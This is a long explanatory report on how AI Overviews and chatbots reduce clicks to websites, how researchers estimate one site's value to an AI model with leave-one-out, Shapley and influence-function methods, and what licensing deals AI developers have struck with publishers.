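The experiment randomly determined who saw the overviews, so differences in people's habits are unlikely to explain the result. On searches without an overview, where the extension changed nothing, the two groups behaved almost the same. The 38% loss already accounts for clicks on links inside the overviews. Agarwal and Sen later wrote that those links received only about 8% of all clicks. The June revision of their paper put the loss at 39.8%, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks*.

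Almost all of the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Overviews further down made no measurable difference, though Google may place them lower on searches where people want to visit a website anyway.

Agarwal and Sen found no sign that AI Overviews make up for lost clicks by encouraging people to search more. They also found that people without overviews were just as satisfied with Google as people with them, and over 95% of each group either noticed no change or weren't sure. A survey after two weeks might miss a benefit as small as a few seconds saved on each search.

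People in the AI Mode group clicked on an average of only 0.36 websites per search. But many of them uninstalled the extension or bypassed it, so those who stayed may have already tended to click on few websites.

The experiment left out phones, and all its participants were people who take paid online surveys. It also counted clicks to every outside website, including shops, so newspapers or gardening sites may have lost more or less than 38%. Hiding an overview may also exaggerate the loss slightly, because if Google had never introduced overviews, it might have shown a short extract from one website at the top of some of those pages, which would have answered some questions too.

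A second experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found fewer visits to publishers and no better experience for users, according to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026).

### Wikipedia, Reddit and newspapers

Google introduced AI Overviews across the US in May 2024 but didn't start making them standard in the EU until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses that delay to compare about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions.

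Between December 2023 and April 2024, the average English article got 4,222 visits a month from search engines. From May to December 2024 it got 3,559, a fall of 15.7%. Visits to the German versions fell 10.8% between the same periods, although few of their readers had AI Overviews. If the English articles had lost the same share as the German ones, they would have averaged about 3,764 visits. The actual figure was 5.45% lower, and the researchers attribute this difference to AI Overviews. A similar comparison with French articles gave a difference of 4.82%.

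Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, and Google showed overviews on only some searches there, so the loss on searches that did show one was probably well above 5%. But the estimate would also include the effect of anything else that affected English readers more than German ones, such as faster adoption of ChatGPT. The researchers found that their result would become uncertain if such a difference exceeded about 40% of the largest change they had seen before the launch, which isn't a wide margin.

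*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier estimate by the same researchers of about 15%, three times the current one. The paper's own study suggests that AI Overviews instead increased activity on the discussion site Reddit. Google doesn't let AI Overviews cite Reddit's sexually explicit communities, although it lists them in ordinary results. Zhang and colleagues compared these communities with Reddit's others between January 2024 and July 2025. After Google extended overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to the explicit ones.

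The increase was larger in communities that share advice and personal experience than in those that mainly answer factual questions. Someone who reads a summary of what it is like to live in Paris may still want to read the whole discussion, but someone who asked for the capital of France has no reason to click. The extra gain for experience-based communities largely disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions.

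Zhang and colleagues counted comments, not visits, and rules that affected only explicit communities, such as age checks, could distort the comparison. Reddit also licenses its data to Google and is among the sources that overviews cite most often. The gardener's pruning page has neither advantage, and an overview can easily replace the kind of factual advice it contains.

Newspapers appear to have done worse than Reddit. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that visits to 30 newspaper sites fell by 13.2%, relative to 100 large retail sites, in the six months after August 2024. Google expanded AI Overviews that month but also released a major update to its search rankings, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

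### What people click on

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center followed nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time when an AI overview appeared and 15% of the time when one didn't. Only 1% clicked on a source inside the overview.

Some of that gap may come from differences in what people were searching for. Someone who wants to know the height of Mount Everest rarely clicks on anything, with or without an overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a paper on the panel data, therefore makes no claim about cause. The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March.

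In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 28% of searches with an overview led to a click among people with ordinary Google. When the extension hid the overviews, people clicked on 46% of the searches that would have had one, so the overviews reduced the share of searches leading to a click by 39%. Comparing searches with and without overviews, as Pew did, would have given a reduction of 44%, because people with ordinary Google clicked on 50% of searches without one. Pew's method therefore probably overstates the effect of AI Overviews, but not by much.

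Chatbots send people to websites even less often. Shi and colleagues studied US desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Many of the ChatGPT sessions didn't replace a website visit, because people also use it for tasks such as writing letters. But ChatGPT increasingly competes with ordinary search. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google.

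### Industry figures and lost income

Publishers and analytics companies report larger falls, but their comparisons are weaker. AllMind AI's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google Search sent publishers 34% fewer visits in a year. The reported falls were 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. AI answers could produce that pattern, but so could a ranking change that favoured large sites.

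Total traffic to the publishers fell by only 6%. A 34% fall in search visits would produce that drop if search supplied about 18% of all visits and nothing else changed. A publisher that got 90% of its visits from search would lose about 31% of its total traffic from the same fall.

Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% from April 2022 to April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. But AI Overviews existed for only the last year of that period. Journalists also tend to choose examples like this because the losses were severe.

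Many brands belonging to members of the UK's Professional Publishers Association reported that their click-through rates had fallen by 10% to 25% in a year even where their search rankings were stable, according to Digiday. A drop in rankings therefore doesn't explain those declines, though the association was collecting this evidence to support its case to the Competition and Markets Authority.

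Some figures suggest that the losses aren't getting steadily worse. The search-data company Semrush found that 38% of searches showing AI Overviews ended without a click in October 2025, down from more than 45% in January, according to AdExchanger's *The AI search reckoning is dismantling open web traffic*. People may have started clicking more, or Google may have begun showing overviews on searches where people were always more likely to click.

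Few of these studies measured income. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated that a site with display adverts earns roughly $9 to $31 per thousand page views. At those rates, a newspaper that lost a million visits a month would lose $9,000 to $31,000, and more if some of the missing readers would have subscribed. If the gardener's site carried adverts and lost 1,500 visits a month, it would lose $13 to $46. A small site can lose much of its audience without losing enough money to justify a legal claim or negotiation.

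Sites may lose contributors as well as income when visits fall. Wikipedia carries no adverts, but the researchers' estimate implies about 100 million fewer visits to its English edition each month, and some of the lost visitors might have become editors.

### Google's claim that clicks are stable

Google says the total number of clicks it sends to websites has been stable and the quality of those clicks has improved. It has not published the yearly totals that outsiders would need to check this.

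The total could be stable even though AI Overviews reduce clicks. If clicks per search fell from 0.64 to 0.52, as in the experiment, searches would have to grow by 23% to make up for it. They may well have grown that much for other reasons, such as more people using Google or using it more often, in which case websites would have received more visits without the overviews. A stable total could also hide large losses for recipe sites if shops and video sites gained.

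The experiment did not support Google's claim about quality. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people who saw overviews and people who didn't in how long they stayed on the sites they visited or how often they left quickly. Even if overviews did lead to slightly longer visits, many publishers would rather have more visits.

The click figures that Google added to Search Console in December are consistent with the experiment, since most of the sites Wilson-Beales checked had lower click-through rates in AI features than in search overall. But the figures can't show how many visits a site has lost. Suppose an overview links to the gardener's page 1,000 times and brings 20 visits. Without the overview, the page might have had 60 visits or only five, but the report would show 20 either way.

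Very small sites may not even get that number. In August, Google didn't show the report to sites with too few appearances in its AI features, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*.

Opting out wouldn't reveal the loss either, because Google can still show an overview based on other sites' pages. An operator who opts out learns how many visits the site's links in the overview were bringing, but not how many the site would get if there were no overview. Google could measure this by hiding overviews from a small random group of users and telling each operator how many visits their site got from that group.

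### What happened to newspapers that blocked AI crawlers

Zhao and Berman reported in December 2025 that blocking AI crawlers reduced large publishers' total traffic by 23% and visits by people by 14%. They compared newspapers that had blocked the crawlers in robots.txt with those that had not yet done so. The drop suggests that AI companies do more than take visits from newspapers, because blocking their crawlers should otherwise do no harm.

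Their April 2026 revision gives a much smaller estimate, a fall in traffic of about 7% within six weeks of blocking. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only one was statistically significant at the 95% level. After about 20 weeks the effect was no longer significant. Among the 500 largest news sites, only the top 50 showed a significant fall, and those ranked 101 to 500 showed none.

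Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a newspaper less often once it blocks them, so fewer people think of visiting it directly. Chatbots might also link to it less, but they sent newspapers few visits at the time.

Neither explanation fits the timing well. Most of the newspapers blocked AI crawlers in 2023, when chatbots relied heavily on what they had learned in training. A new line in robots.txt doesn't change an already trained model, so it's hard to see how it could reduce a newspaper's visits by 7% within six weeks. Something else may have changed at the same time. The researchers found that 19 of the 24 newspapers that blocked AI crawlers made no other changes to robots.txt, but a higher subscription price or a smaller marketing budget wouldn't appear in that file.

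The main comparison also ended before AI Overviews began in May 2024, and the newspapers were blocking crawlers that play no part in ordinary Google results. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a site would lose by leaving AI Overviews today. The gardener has little reason to expect a loss from blocking OpenAI's training crawler, as long as the new lines in robots.txt don't block Googlebot by mistake.

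### Harm from grounding and harm from training

Google bases its AI Overviews on pages it retrieves, as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) explains, so an overview can directly replace a visit to one of those pages.

The site that loses the visit may not be the one that supplied the answer. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, clicks fell most for the top ordinary result, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, when an AI overview appeared above it. Google may have based the overview on other pages. If it paid only for the pages it retrieved, some of the sites that lost visits would get nothing.

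The harm also depends on who gives the answer. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that in late 2024 the Washington Post tested AI answers in its own site search, each citing up to five of its articles. The newspaper doesn't lose a visit when one of those answers satisfies a reader, because the reader is already on its site.

Training harms a website less directly, by helping to produce a model that can answer questions without the website. The best evidence predates ChatGPT Search, so retrieval can't explain much of the decline it shows. Zhang and colleagues cite research that found the number of questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They also cite work by Padilla and colleagues, who found that people who started using chatbots made about 20% fewer web searches, and that smaller websites lost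 the most browsing. Early chatbot users may have been changing their habits anyway, though.

Shi and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of adding retrieval to a trained model. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI gave web search to people who used ChatGPT without an account. They compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT that way with 429 that used Google's Gemini. They detected no overall change in how much the ChatGPT households used ordinary search engines, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest rise or fall. Among the households that had searched least, ordinary searches fell by about 36%. For those households, at least, ChatGPT became a better substitute for a search engine once it could retrieve pages.

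A more direct experiment would show some people no AI answer, others an answer based only on the model's training, and others a grounded answer. If the ungrounded answers reduced visits to websites nearly as much as the grounded ones, publishers could reasonably attribute most of their losses to training.

Even that result wouldn't show that training on a particular site had harmed it. If OpenAI had left out the gardener's pages, the model could have learned the same things from other gardening sites, and the gardener would have lost the same visits. The loss comes from training on gardening sites as a group. Traffic evidence therefore supports payment for grounding much better than it supports a separate training fee for each site. It gives some support to a collective training payment, such as a levy, for harm to a whole group of sites.

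Stack Overflow may be an exception, because it supplied so much of the public discussion of programming problems that a model trained without it would probably have been a weaker competitor. By contrast, an archive that few people ever visited might have text that is useful for training even though AI answers take almost no readers from it. It would have to base its claim to payment on what the text adds to the model.

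## What one website's content is worth to an AI model

Researchers can estimate how much each source adds to a small AI model, but they still have no reliable way to do this for one hobby site in a model trained on much of the web. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. When several sites cover the same subject, one common method assigns almost no value to each, while another divides the whole value among them.

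The simplest measure is a site's share of the tokens in the training set. If a gardener's pages supplied 100,000 of a trillion tokens and the developer set aside $100 million for websites, the gardener would get $10. But this measure values a page of spam as highly as a page of original reporting of the same length. It also rewards operators for publishing more text, whether or not a model learns anything from it.

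### Two sites on the same subject

Leave-one-out value measures how much worse a model becomes when the developer removes one site from its training data:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Here $N$ is the set of all sites, $i$ is the site in question and $N \setminus \{i\}$ is every site except $i$. The function $v$ gives the value of a model trained on a given set of sites. This value could be a test score or an amount of money.

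Suppose two sites both cover apple growing. A model trained on either site alone is worth 80, a model trained on both is worth 100, and a model trained on neither is worth 0. Removing one site lowers the model's value from 100 to 80, so each site has a leave-one-out value of 20. If the developer paid those amounts, the sites would get 40 between them, although the model would be worthless without them.

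The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is the average value a site adds across every order in which the developer could add the sites. Site A adds 80 if it comes first and 20 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is 50. B also gets 50, and the two shares add up to the full 100.

The general formula is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

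- $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of site $i$, and $n$ is the total number of sites.
- $S$ is a group of sites that doesn't include $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of sites in it. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one.
- The square brackets contain the value that site $i$ adds to the group.
- The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the sites in $S$ come before $i$. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1.

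For site A, the group $S$ is either empty or contains only B. Each case has a weight of one half, which gives ½ × 80 + ½ × 20 = 50.

A third apple site, C, is also worth 80 alone. Any two of the sites are worth 95 together, and all three are worth 100. A site adds 80 if it comes first, 15 if second and 5 if third, for an average of about 33.3.

| | Leave-one-out value of each site | Total for all sites | Shapley value of each site | Total for all sites |
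|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two sites | 20 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Three sites | 5 | 15 | 33.3 | 100 |

A developer could truthfully tell each of the three operators that losing their site would cost it only 5. If it bargained with them separately, it could get all their content for 15. If the operators bargained together, they could threaten to withhold content worth 100 in total. The example illustrates the problem with Google's claim that no single piece of content has value.

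The Shapley value is not a prediction of what a developer would pay. The example also ignores the developer's computers and engineers, and counting their contribution would reduce the amount left for websites.

The case for using the Shapley value is that only it meets four conditions, which *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) sets out: the shares must add up to the total, interchangeable sources must get equal shares, a source that never adds anything must get nothing, and values from separate tasks must add together. Publishers are most likely to dispute the condition on interchangeable sources, because an original article and a good copy of it are interchangeable to a model.

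### Shapley values for real models

An exact calculation requires a value for every combination of sites. Two sites have four combinations, and 20 sites have more than a million. The developer would have to train a new model for nearly every combination.

In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced Data Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to training data. They added data in random orders and measured the effect of each addition, which avoided having to try every combination. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) explains that later additions tend to matter less, so the software stops once their effect is negligible and counts the rest as zero. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes an estimate that uses 64 random orders and a smaller substitute model. These shortcuts save a lot of computation but still require repeated training, and a source's value to a substitute may differ from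 its value to the real model.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate how much each text contributes to a model without retraining it. Each time a batch of texts updates the model's parameters, the software estimates how much each text in the batch reduced the model's error on a chosen test. It then adds up these amounts for each text over the whole training run.

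In the simpler version, a text gets credit if training on it moves the model's parameters in a direction that improves the test result. A more elaborate version accounts for overlap between texts in the same batch, so near-copies share the credit.

The researchers tested both versions on GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters), which took around four days to train on one graphics processor. The simpler version added very little training time, and its estimate of each adjustment's effect was generally within 10% of the true figure. The elaborate version roughly doubled the training time and reduced the error to below 4%. These errors are for single adjustments, so they don't show that the method could price a website to within 4%.

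About 16% of the texts had negative values, meaning they made the model worse on the chosen test. When retrained without them, the model reached the same error level in about 25% fewer steps. Some operators who expect payment may therefore have supplied pages that made a developer's model worse.

Another of their experiments supports publishers' claim that a page can contribute to an answer that doesn't repeat it. They paired a Wikipedia article about a musician with a newly written story on a similar topic. In tests of this kind, their method ranked the original article around 140th of roughly 320,000 training texts by its contribution to the new text, while a search based on matching words ranked it around 20,900th. The high rank means the article contributed more than most texts, but its contribution could still have been tiny.

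### Dividing revenue by Shapley shares

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each copyright owner a royalty share equal to its Shapley value divided by the sum of all owners' Shapley values, with negative values counted as zero. The value of a combination of sources would depend on how likely a model trained on it was to produce the output the user received. The AI company would keep part of the revenue to cover its costs.

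The idea was tested on Pythia, a language model with 410 million parameters. The model was first trained on general web text, then fine-tuned on different combinations of five collections, including medical abstracts, Wikipedia and European Parliament proceedings. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, as expected, and the parliamentary proceedings had a negative value.

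In a related test with image generators, the researchers requested pictures unrelated to any of the owners' work, and the royalty shares came out nearly equal. Because the shares always add up to 100%, the scheme would pay all the owners even when none of them had contributed much to the output. Requiring a minimum contribution for payment would prevent this.

The researchers expected their scheme to work best with a handful of owners, since five owners have only 32 possible combinations. They warned that a very small source would get a minimal share, which random variation between training runs could obscure. A developer could avoid this problem by treating all gardening sites, for example, as one owner, but would then need a simpler rule to divide the money among them.

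### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions are a cheaper way to approximate leave-one-out value. The basic formula is:

$$\text{influence} = g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_{\text{page}}$$

The gradient $g_{\text{page}}$ lists how the model's error on a training page changes as each parameter changes, and $g_{\text{test}}$ does the same for a test answer. $H$ describes how those gradients change as the parameters move, and the formula uses its inverse to correct for this. The symbol $\top$ means that the software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score means that learning from the page should also have improved the answer.

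In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) applied a faster valuation method to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a dataset of a billion tokens. It processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as the previous method and used a fifth of the memory. But a fair valuation has to cover every training text, which takes about as much computing as one pass of training. The researchers estimate that this often costs more than $1 million for a large language model, which is affordable for Google but not for a local newspaper that wants to check Google's figures.

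Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For facts that only the model trained with them had learned, they checked whether influence functions identified those sentences as the source.

At best, 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the best result was 26%. Many of the other sentences named only one half, such as Paris without France. A model can learn from indirect evidence, so these may not be mistakes, but they would make it hard to justify paying one site instead of another. The researchers warned that errors could lead to "unfair compensation".

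Their largest training set had only 5.6 billion tokens, so the results may not apply to commercial models. However, they cite earlier work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring only 30% to 55% of the time. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) adds that redundancy makes attribution less accurate, which makes common advice on pruning harder to value.

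Better estimates wouldn't solve the bargaining problem. A perfect estimate of leave-one-out value would still give each of the three apple sites 5.

### Training without refused sites or news

Researchers can measure the value of a large group of sites more directly by training a model without them. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues did this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), using models of 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a collection of educational web pages. They removed every site that refused at least one AI crawler on a list in January 2025, which cut the collection by 8%. For another model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut it by about another 4%.

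| Training text | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---:|
| All sites | 42.5 |
| Without refused sites | 42.8 |
| Without refused sites or the listed news publishers | 42.6 |

The model trained without the refused sites probably scored slightly higher by chance. Its lead came from one test, on working out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the model trained on all sites would have led by about 0.3 points. The refused sites made no measurable difference to general knowledge.

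Medical sites were an exception. The researchers took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without refused sites and continued its training with the refused medical sites included. It scored 63.0% on one set of biomedical questions, compared with 61.4% when the continued training left those sites out. On another set, covering public health and science, it scored 46.9%, compared with 44.5%.

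The models trained without refused sites also did slightly worse on questions about particular New York Times articles, scoring 27.5% instead of 28.9%. Removing the rest of the news publishers lowered the score only to 27.3%.

The losses were so small partly because other sites had republished the missing text. Before the filter removed the New York Times site, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with one of the newspaper's pages. Afterwards 0.267% still did, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained. The experiment measured what the model lost without access to publishers' websites, but not what it would have lost if their reporters had never done the work. To measure that, researchers would also have to remove every copy and rewrite.

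The effect could be greater on larger models, because they can retain more obscure facts. Commercial developers could repeat the experiment with their own models, which would produce much better evidence than a university can afford to.

For now, the experiment suggests that news publishers can do little to damage a general model by refusing to let their content be used for training, even if they all refuse together. It also weakens developers' argument that they can't respect refusals. Three of the researchers later led the Apertus project, which built a set of open Swiss language models. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers removed the content of any site that had blocked at least one listed AI crawler, including pages collected before the block.

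### Tracing sources in a grounded answer

A site's contribution is much easier to trace in grounding than in training. Each answer draws on a short list of retrieved pages, so software can remove one page and generate the answer again. Eight pages have 255 non-empty combinations, and testing each one requires generating a new answer, not training a new model.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) tested this on AI summaries of Amazon reviews. The model was asked two questions about each of 24 products and given eight reviews for each question. Splitting the credit equally missed the reviews' Shapley values by more than 150% on average, and splitting it by relevance to the question missed by more than 30%. Average percentage errors can exaggerate the problem when some true shares are tiny. For example, an equal share of 12.5% for a review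 worth 1% counts as an error of 1,150%.

The method that Patel and colleagues developed, MaxShapley, is cheaper because it doesn't generate new answers. It works in three steps:

1. A language model breaks the answer into key points.
2. It scores how well each retrieved page supports each point.
3. Software divides the credit for each point according to those scores.

Suppose one page supports a point with a score of 0.9 and another with 0.6. Each page gets half of the 0.6 that both provide, and the higher-scoring page also gets the remaining 0.3, so the credits are 0.6 and 0.3. The method used less than 6% of the tokens that a full Shapley calculation needed, and its results largely matched people's judgments of which pages were relevant.

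Counting the links in an answer takes almost no effort but is less reliable. According to *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), a link can appear beside a statement that the linked page doesn't support. A system can also select a page and hardly use it.

### Facts that many publishers report

Tracing an answer to a page doesn't show how easily another page could have replaced it. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Microsoft Research, examined answers to 1,974 searches about the conflict between the US and Iran. The study broke articles into separate facts and comments and recorded which publishers carried each one.

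Among the pages retrieved for a single answer, 86.2% of the cited facts and comments appeared to come from only one publisher. Across all the articles the researchers collected, only 27.2% did, and the average item appeared in the work of 22.4 publishers. A payment system based only on retrieved pages would therefore treat many replaceable pages as unique and pay nothing to publishers that had the same information but whose pages weren't retrieved.

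Once the copies are visible, someone has to decide which publishers deserve credit. The researchers compared splitting the credit equally among all the publishers carrying an item with paying only the first to publish it. Both rules give Shapley values, but they define a publisher's contribution differently.

| | Equal split | First publisher only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of payments to established news outlets | 41.9% | 46.3–49.6% |
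| Share of payments to the 50 best-paid publishers | 50.1% | 68.5% |
| Contributing publishers that get nothing | 0% | 34.6% |

Under an equal split, a newspaper earns less from a scoop as more competitors repeat it. Paying only the first publisher corrects this but relies on accurate publication times. Only a third of the established outlets' pages had exact ones. One specialised site rose from 95th place to 4th under this rule. The researchers thought its recorded times made it look early, and didn't believe it had broken the stories.

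The study covered one heavily reported news story, so the average number of publishers per fact is probably lower for ordinary subjects. An observation about a rare local apple variety might appear on only one site, although few people would ask about it.

### Payment would change what people publish

All these experiments estimated the value of pages written by people who didn't expect to be paid for their contribution to a model. Once payments depend on these scores, some operators will try to raise theirs.

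Copying would be one way. In the two-site example, suppose A's owner puts a copy of the site online under another name, and the copy adds nothing once the original is in the training data. The Shapley values become 30 for A, 30 for the copy and 40 for B, so A's owner gets 60 instead of 50, at B's expense. If a stranger made the copy instead, A's owner would get only 30.

Developers can remove exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to find. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested a defence that groups near-copies and values each group as one source. On artificial data, it cut the return on copying from 1.74 to 0.96 times the honest payment.

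Grouping near-copies doesn't help when an operator divides different pages among several sites, because there are no copies to find. Suppose two sources are worthless apart and worth 1 together, so each has a Shapley value of ½. If the owner of one splits it into two sources that are both essential, each of the three sources gets ⅓, and that owner's share rises from ½ to ⅔. Burnat and Davidson proved that no system can pay exact Shapley shares to every registered name and also remove the incentive to register more names. A payment scheme would therefore have to check who owns each site.

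*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "shell company attack" for splitting one owner's data among several names. To counter this, the paper calculates a value for each item of data and adds up the values of each owner's items. Dividing the same items among more names then doesn't change the owner's total, but an owner could still gain by adding copies.

### Choosing the test and checking the result

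A page's value also depends on the test used to measure it. When Wang and colleagues measured contributions to a mathematical text in their single-run experiment, scientific papers made up a far larger share of the total contribution than of the training data, while general web pages had a value of about zero. The gardener's site would presumably score badly on that test and better on one about fruit trees. Real users' questions would be a fairer basis for payment, but the single-run method requires the test to be chosen before training begins, when nobody knows what users will ask.

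If a developer published the test it used to value content, operators could write pages to match it, but without the test they couldn't check their payments. To check a training valuation properly, an outsider would also need the training data and access to the model, which most developers don't share.

Grounding payments would be easier to audit. MaxShapley needs only the question, the retrieved pages and the answer, so an independent auditor with the search company's logs could repeat the calculation. Mobius and colleagues suggest letting publishers inspect the facts credited to them, the publication times, and which other publishers carried each fact.

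Companies are starting to pay for contributions, although website operators have few ways to check the amounts. Google has a pilot for grounded answers. Parallel, a start-up building a search engine for AI agents, has launched a scheme that estimates each source's Shapley value, according to *Compensation Design* (2026). An auditor could check whether such a scheme divides its money correctly, but negotiation or law would still determine the total.

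## Can licensing deals and per-use payments reach most websites?

Most website operators earn nothing from AI companies. The largest known payments have gone to big news publishers and Reddit, and Google pays websites mainly for displaying news. Operators of small sites can now use free or cheap tools to set a price for their pages, but they can't make any AI company buy.

### Deals with large publishers

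The best-documented payments come from deals in which an AI developer pays a publisher a fixed fee to use its content for several years. The companies rarely disclose the amounts, so most figures come from journalists' sources.

| Deal | Reported value | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | Use of current and archived articles in ChatGPT's answers and to improve OpenAI's products |
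| Reddit and Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | Structured access to posts, for training and for display |
| Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) and OpenAI, 2024 | At least $16 million a year | Training, and display with links in ChatGPT |
| New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Training, and summaries and short extracts in products such as Alexa |

The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported the News Corp and New York Times figures. The News Corp total includes credits for using OpenAI's technology, so not all of it is cash. Reuters reported the Reddit figure, and Adweek reported the Dotdash Meredith figure.

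Together the four deals are worth about $150 million a year, but Amazon's payments would be less than 1% of the New York Times's annual revenue, about $2.6 billion in 2024.

None of these figures is a price for training alone, because each deal also covers display or access, and the fee may partly buy the developer protection from a lawsuit. The New York Times spent $10.8 million on its generative AI litigation in 2024, so other developers know it is willing to sue, but the gardener can't threaten them with a lawsuit on that scale.

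Google's deal with Reddit is hard to reconcile with its view that training on open pages should be free, because anyone can read most Reddit posts without logging in. Google would say that it paid for a fast, orderly feed of posts, not for permission to train on them. Either way, Reddit could charge because it could cut off the feed. Reddit doesn't share the money with the people who wrote the posts.

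More recent deals have focused on supplying current information for AI answers. In December 2025, Meta signed agreements with publishers including CNN, Fox News, Le Monde and USA Today to bring current news into its chatbot. The same month, Stein and Zaidi (2025) announced in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* that Google was working with the Associated Press and three other organisations to supply real-time information to the Gemini app.

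In February 2026 the Financial Times licensed its journalism to Google for several AI pilot projects, Press Gazette reported. Its chief executive, Jon Slade, said it had been "a long road". If a publisher of that size finds it slow to reach terms with Google, individual negotiation is not realistic for a hobby site.

### Google's payments for displaying news

Google runs two older programmes that pay publishers for display. According to Erickson, Extended News Previews pays more than 5,500 European publications for press content that Google shows in Search, including in its generative AI features. News Showcase pays publishers for panels of articles they select themselves and has more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries.

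Google's newer AI pilot with news publishers has grown quickly. Google planned to start with about 20 national outlets, according to Bloomberg's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025). It launched the pilot that December and named nine partners, including the Guardian, Der Spiegel and the Washington Post. The pilot had more than 200 publications by June 2026, and Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us* (2026) put the total at 400 in October.

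In the pilot, Google has been testing AI-written overviews of articles on the participating publications' Google News pages, along with audio briefings. Stein and Zaidi wrote that, through its commercial partnerships, Google pays for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs". An API lets one company's software fetch data from another's, so Google gets articles in a cleaner form than it would by crawling.

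That description doesn't mention training. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) reports more broadly that Google pays for the delivery and use of content "to develop new AI features". This could mean fine-tuning a model on the articles, or just designing a page that displays them.

### The terms of the news pilot

The Information reports that Google wants broad rights, possibly including training, in its news AI pilot, which would replace the old Google News fee. Google replied that it had been expanding its partnerships to explore "how AI can drive more engaged audiences", according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026). In that statement, Google neither confirmed nor denied that the contracts cover training.

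If the report is right, the price of the training rights depends on how the new fee compares with the old one. Suppose a magazine gets £20,000 a year for appearing in Google News. If Google offers it £30,000 for display and training together, the magazine gets at most £10,000 for the training rights. If the new offer is also £20,000, Google gets the training rights for nothing, although the contract would look like a paid training licence.

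Google has also reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot deals if they opt out of AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). A publisher would then have to weigh the fee as well as the lost clicks before using the opt-out control that the CMA required. The CMA's rules forbid Google from penalising a site in ordinary search for refusing AI use, but they may not stop Google from withholding a payment it never had to offer. Google could reasonably argue that it shouldn't pay for AI features a publisher has left, though this argument is weaker if the fee replaces one the publisher already received for ordinary display.

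Most of Google's programmes don't pay for training, at least as the company describes them:

| Google's payments | Who receives them | What they are for | Do they cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended News Previews | More than 5,500 European publications | Display in Search, including AI features | Not as described |
| News Showcase | More than 2,800 news partners | Display of selected articles | Not as described |
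| News AI pilot | 400 publications | Display, delivery and new AI features | Possibly, according to The Information |
| AI contribution pilot | About 100 publishers | Significant contributions to AI answers | No |
| Deals for specialised content | Owners of non-public material | Access and delivery | Yes, in at least some cases |

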